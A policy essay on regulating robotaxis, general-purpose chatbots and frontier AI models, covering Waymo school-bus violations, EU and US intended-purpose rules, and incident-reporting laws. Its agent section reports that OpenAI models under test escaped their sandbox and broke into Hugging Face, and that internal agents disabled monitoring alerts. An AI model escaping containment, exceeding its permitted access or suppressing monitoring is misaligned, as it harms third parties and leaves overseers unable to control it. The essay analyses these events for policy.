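Delay is common. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2023) found that NHTSA's defects office had improved its data systems and its way of ranking risks but missed its timeliness goals. Motor1's *Feds fault NHTSA on deadline failures* reports that 33 of 35 sampled investigations from 2018 to 2021 overran. NHTSA then aimed to finish a preliminary evaluation in 120 days and an engineering analysis in a year. It now allows eight months and 18 months, so it could meet its targets more often without working any faster.

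### Restrict first, or wait for proof?

Koopman argues that Waymo should have kept its cars away from school buses until it could prove to the districts that the cars would stop. His criterion is that a robotaxi should be at least as safe in each specific situation as a careful and competent human driver. A good average safety record in other situations does not excuse a known failure, and parents in Austin never agreed to the experiment. The company also holds nearly all the evidence, so if regulators wait for proof of danger, it benefits from producing that evidence slowly.

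A Waymo spokesperson responded by citing the company's overall record, telling The Independent that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers. Waymo had also said that the November update made its cars better than people at stopping for school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Austin's counts do not support that second claim. Koopman compares 24 violations by about 200 robotaxis, or 12 per 100 cars, with roughly one per 100 for cars driven by people. A robotaxi probably drives about four times as far as a private car, so the gap per mile is roughly three to one. Human drivers also fail to stop, and on 12 January five of them passed the same bus as the Waymo car.

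The overall record still matters, because passengers who cannot take a robotaxi may travel with a more dangerous driver. Suppose Austin's 200 cars each drive 1,000 miles a week, a third of them in the hours the district wanted closed. Over a 36-week school year, the closure would remove 2.4 million robotaxi miles. Waymo's published comparison implies that its cars have about 0.2 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles than human drivers. If human drivers replaced all of those miles, the closure would lead to about one extra serious crash every two years.

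At 1.5 illegal passes a week, the closure would also prevent 54 a year. It would save more people from serious harm than it hurt if at least one pass in about 110 seriously injured a child. Nobody knows the true proportion. Twenty-four passes without a collision show only that it is probably below one in eight, so either side could be right.

A narrower restriction could be easier to justify. Koopman suggests that Waymo's cars avoid scheduled bus stops when buses are due, or treat every stopped school bus as if children were getting off. If such a restriction removed a tenth of the miles and prevented the same passes, it would be worthwhile even if only one pass in 1,100 hurt a child. It would also cost Waymo less than closing for eight hours a day.

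Waymo has accepted narrow restrictions elsewhere. In April 2026 it tightened its weather limits and changed its maps because its cars could drive into standing water on faster roads, while the software remedy was still in development, according to NHTSA (2026). After cars entered closed construction zones on freeways, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could find the causes, according to its recall report to NHTSA (2026). Freeway service resumed on 25 June, nine days after the company began installing the fix.

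When a service fails repeatedly in a situation the regulator can define, the regulator could normally restrict the service in that situation at once, leave the rest running, and lift the restriction when the company passes a test agreed in advance. The restriction would be hard to justify where the situation is so common that avoiding it means closing the service, or where the alternative is known to be worse. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times its vehicles had encountered school buses. That number would make it possible to set such a test for school buses, and the agency could publish it without revealing how the software works.

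## How are chatbots and agents with no fixed purpose judged?

A regulator can set a test for how robotaxis behave near school buses because the cars have a clear purpose. A general-purpose chatbot has no single job. The same model may advise a patient about chest pain, an electrician about a cable and a grid operator about an overloaded line. Most safety law classifies a product by its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider states in its instructions, technical documents and sales material. For a chatbot, those documents may describe little more than a helpful assistant.

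### Intended purpose without a fixed use

The European Commission addresses chatbots and agents with no fixed purpose in the general principles of its draft guidelines on high-risk AI. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as part of the system's intended purpose and classifies the system as high-risk. This applies particularly when the uses are feasible and foreseeable given what the system can do. Read literally, the draft would classify most popular chatbots as high-risk, since companies advertise them for almost anything.

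A provider can avoid this by limiting the uses, but the limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all its materials. A sentence in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. For instance, a provider has probably not excluded emergency triage if its terms ban it but its advertisements show a parent typing a child's symptoms into the chatbot.

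Under the draft, a system's classification still depends on how the provider presents it, not on what people do with it. The AI Act's "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is by definition outside a system's intended purpose. If a provider consistently states that its chatbot is not for running power grids, and grid engineers use it for that anyway, their use is misuse. The chatbot may then stay outside the high-risk category however common the practice becomes. The Act requires providers to plan for foreseeable misuse only if their systems are already high-risk.

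A business that gives a general-purpose chatbot a high-risk purpose, for example by selling it to hospitals for emergency triage, takes over the provider's duties. This makes sense because the business knows the setting and can test the chatbot in it. The rule does not protect a patient who asks the ordinary chatbot a medical question at home.

### Does "not for medical use" settle the matter?

Under the EU's AI Act, a health chatbot could be high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside check, or if it is intended for emergency patient triage, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. Both routes depend on intended purpose, so a notice that the chatbot is not for medical use helps the provider only if everything else the provider publishes is consistent with it. A company that also offers a dedicated health feature would struggle to argue that its chatbot is not for medical use.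 However, regulating only that feature would miss most of the risk if users behave like the early users of ChatGPT's health features, who mostly asked about health elsewhere in the product.

US law also starts from intent. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Federal rules allow evidence of that intent to come from advertising, the product's design and how the company sells it, so a notice is one piece of evidence among several. The FDA states that its existing digital health policies still apply to software functions that meet the definition of a device, including those intended for patients or caregivers. Because it regulates by function, the agency could in principle treat a chatbot's triage advice as a device without regulating its help with essays. In practice the two would be hard to separate, since the same model produces both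 and a conversation can move from one to the other in a sentence.

So a notice does not settle a chatbot's status in either place. It is also a weak safeguard, because someone with chest pain may well ignore small print under a confident answer.

### Duties on the model's developer

A second approach regulates the company that trains the model, whatever people later use it for. California takes this approach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the state trusts AI companies to manage the risks and disclose their evidence because they have most of the technical expertise, and gives public bodies some power to check that evidence.

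The EU, California and New York each require developers of the largest models to report certain incidents. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act sets the EU requirement, and a voluntary code of practice explains it in more detail. The state rules are in California's *SB 53* (2025) and New York's RAISE Act, which *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) rewrote to match California's law more closely.

| | EU: Article 55 and its code | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
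|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ calculations in training | Above 10²⁶ calculations | Above 10²⁶ calculations |
| Reportable event | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious cybersecurity breach | A "critical safety incident" | The same as in California |
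| Deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for imminent risks | An office in the Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority for imminent risks |
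| Status in December 2026 | In force since August 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the EU code's reporting deadlines depend on the severity of the incident. Developers have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. One death or serious injury can be enough to require a report.

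California and New York recognise four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

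A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

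New York's deadline is shorter and can start earlier. Its 72 hours run from when the developer determines, or has enough information to reasonably believe, that an incident has occurred, while California's 15 days run from discovery. New York's fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York's regulator can also write further rules and has already opened registration for large developers (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). Both laws could face a federal challenge because a presidential order tells federal agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome (DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier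 AI Developers* (2026)).

The public will not see the individual reports, because both states exempt them from public records laws. California must produce an anonymised summary every year from January 2027, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, and New York must do so from January 2028. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it is unclear what consequences a report in California will have.

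### A cable that is too thin

An electrician asks a chatbot what size of cable a new electric oven needs. The chatbot recommends a cable that is too thin, and the electrician installs it without checking a published table. Months later the cable overheats inside a wall, and the fire badly burns two people.

Product safety law covers the oven and the cable, but neither was faulty. The chatbot is not a safety component of either, and household wiring is not critical infrastructure, so the chatbot's provider would have nothing to report under Article 73 of the AI Act. No medical regulator is involved. The electrician may be liable, which gives electricians a reason to check a chatbot's answers, but holding one electrician liable does not correct an answer that thousands of others may receive.

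The fire is also far too small for the laws in California and New York, but the main obstacle is that their list of catastrophic events does not include ordinary wrong advice. If the chatbot's answer had led to a hotel fire that killed 60 people, the developer would still have no incident to report, because the model did not help with a weapon, commit a crime or evade anyone's control.

Requiring a single incident also excludes harm that builds up slowly. Suppose electricians ask a million such questions a year, and one in 500 answers leads them to install a dangerously thin cable. If 1% of those 2,000 circuits catch fire and each fire seriously injures three people, the chatbot contributes to 60 serious injuries a year in 20 separate fires.

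Article 55 comes closest to covering this case, because severe burns to two people could count as serious harm to health. But the developer has to know about the incident, and may not find out. A fire investigator examines the cable and perhaps questions the electrician, who may not remember where the number came from. Much the same problem arises when a chatbot wrongly tells a patient to wait during a severe asthma attack, as ChatGPT Health did in tests, unless a regulator treats the chatbot as a medical device.

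### When outputs are actions

The electrician had a chance to check the answer. But an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, may turn its outputs into actions on other people's computers before anyone reads those outputs.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them in an isolated test environment, with the filters that normally prevent cyberattacks switched off to measure their full ability. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently in search of information about the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

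No person could have approved those actions one by one. At ten seconds each, 17,000 approvals would take 47 hours. The number of actions also makes rare errors likely. If each action had a one in 100,000 chance of being something no supervisor would allow, a run of 17,000 would include at least one such action about 16% of the time (1 − 0.99999¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.16). At one in 10,000, the chance would be 82%. This calculation assumes that actions are independent, which real ones are not, since an agent that finds a way around one restriction may use it repeatedly. Even so, an error rate that is acceptable for single answers can be far too high for an agent.

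The safeguards were also badly placed. The filters were off, so much depended on isolating the test environment. When that failed, the victim discovered the attack before the developer did. According to Reuters, as cited in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted. A duty to report is of little use until the company knows what has happened.

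Intended purpose is little help in judging this case either. One of the models had not been released, so it had no customers or instructions for use, and the company it harmed was not using it. Nobody is known to have been physically hurt. But an agent able to break into a technology company might also break into a hospital or a waterworks, where the same loss of control could endanger the public.

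*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials decided the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The test setting does not fully explain this decision, because the law's exception for tests applies only to deception. The greater obstacle is that loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. SB 53 does require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks from models they use internally and to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments. The EU code is broader on this point, since it makes a serious cybersecurity breach reportable even if nobody is hurt.

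### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in state court, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He argues that this is a public nuisance, a long-established legal ground for suing over conduct that harms or endangers the public. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to make changes and give up any profits from these practices.

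A nuisance claim avoids the limits of both approaches because it does not depend on what a product is for or how many people have died. But it has serious limits of its own, since the allegations are unproven, a judge may take years to rule on them, and an order would bind only one company. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to its stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it has published since the break-in. If the problem is shared, that is a good reason to have a general rule as well as a lawsuit.

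The lawsuit also cites OpenAI's report in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This behaviour is closer to California's category of deception than the break-in was. Whether it would be reportable depends on whether the agents deceived the company and whether the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, which the developer judges first, in private.

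### Reporting before anyone is hurt

The simplest change would be to report dangerous behaviour before it injures anyone. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could both bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would go further and count loss of control as an incident even if it caused no harm (*Congress moves at tech pace*).

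The strongest objection is that loss of control is hard to define without a threshold of harm. Agents in tests often do things nobody requested, and a duty to report all of them could make the serious cases hard to find. OpenAI's definition avoids that problem but is too narrowly based on the last accident. It would exclude an agent that got into a waterworks and stopped its pumps without compromising confidential information. A better trigger for reporting might be any unauthorised action by a model on someone else's system, which is fairly easy to recognise and should be rare.

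### Judging by actual use

No change of this kind would help with the cable, because the chatbot's advice involved no loss of control. To cover advice, a regulator could classify a chatbot by how people use it. For example, if more than a million people a week asked it about symptoms, the provider would owe duties for health advice regardless of its terms of service. Companies can estimate such numbers, as OpenAI has done for health questions.

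But people use a popular chatbot for nearly everything, so its provider could owe the duties of every sector at once. The cheapest response would be to refuse whole categories of questions, and people would then lose good answers, including correct advice to go to hospital. Measuring use in detail would also mean analysing private conversations. These objections are strong if one common use makes the entire chatbot high-risk, but weaker if heavy use triggers duties only for that function, such as testing the chatbot's advice on symptoms and publishing the results.

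### Independent testing of common functions

Outside testers could examine each widely used function, such as triage or electrical advice, whenever a developer releases a major new version. They would report both dangerous reassurance and needless alarms, without first having to establish what the chatbot was for. Testing could also address a weakness in California's law. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer and colleagues also want California to strengthen its evaluation system.

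The main objection is that test scores may not predict real harm. The health tests described earlier gave very different miss rates for the same emergencies when researchers changed the wording and the answer format. Developers could also tune a model to a known test without making it safer elsewhere. Testers can reduce both problems by keeping their cases secret, replacing them often and basing them on real conversations that users have agreed to share. Even then, the results would be more reliable for judging whether a new version is worse than the old one than for estimating how many people it will hurt. Comparing versions is still valuable when one update reaches every user.

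Testers would also need legal protection. LawAI points out that SB 53 does not protect outside testers from retaliation, so a company could stop working with one that reported a danger in its model to the state.
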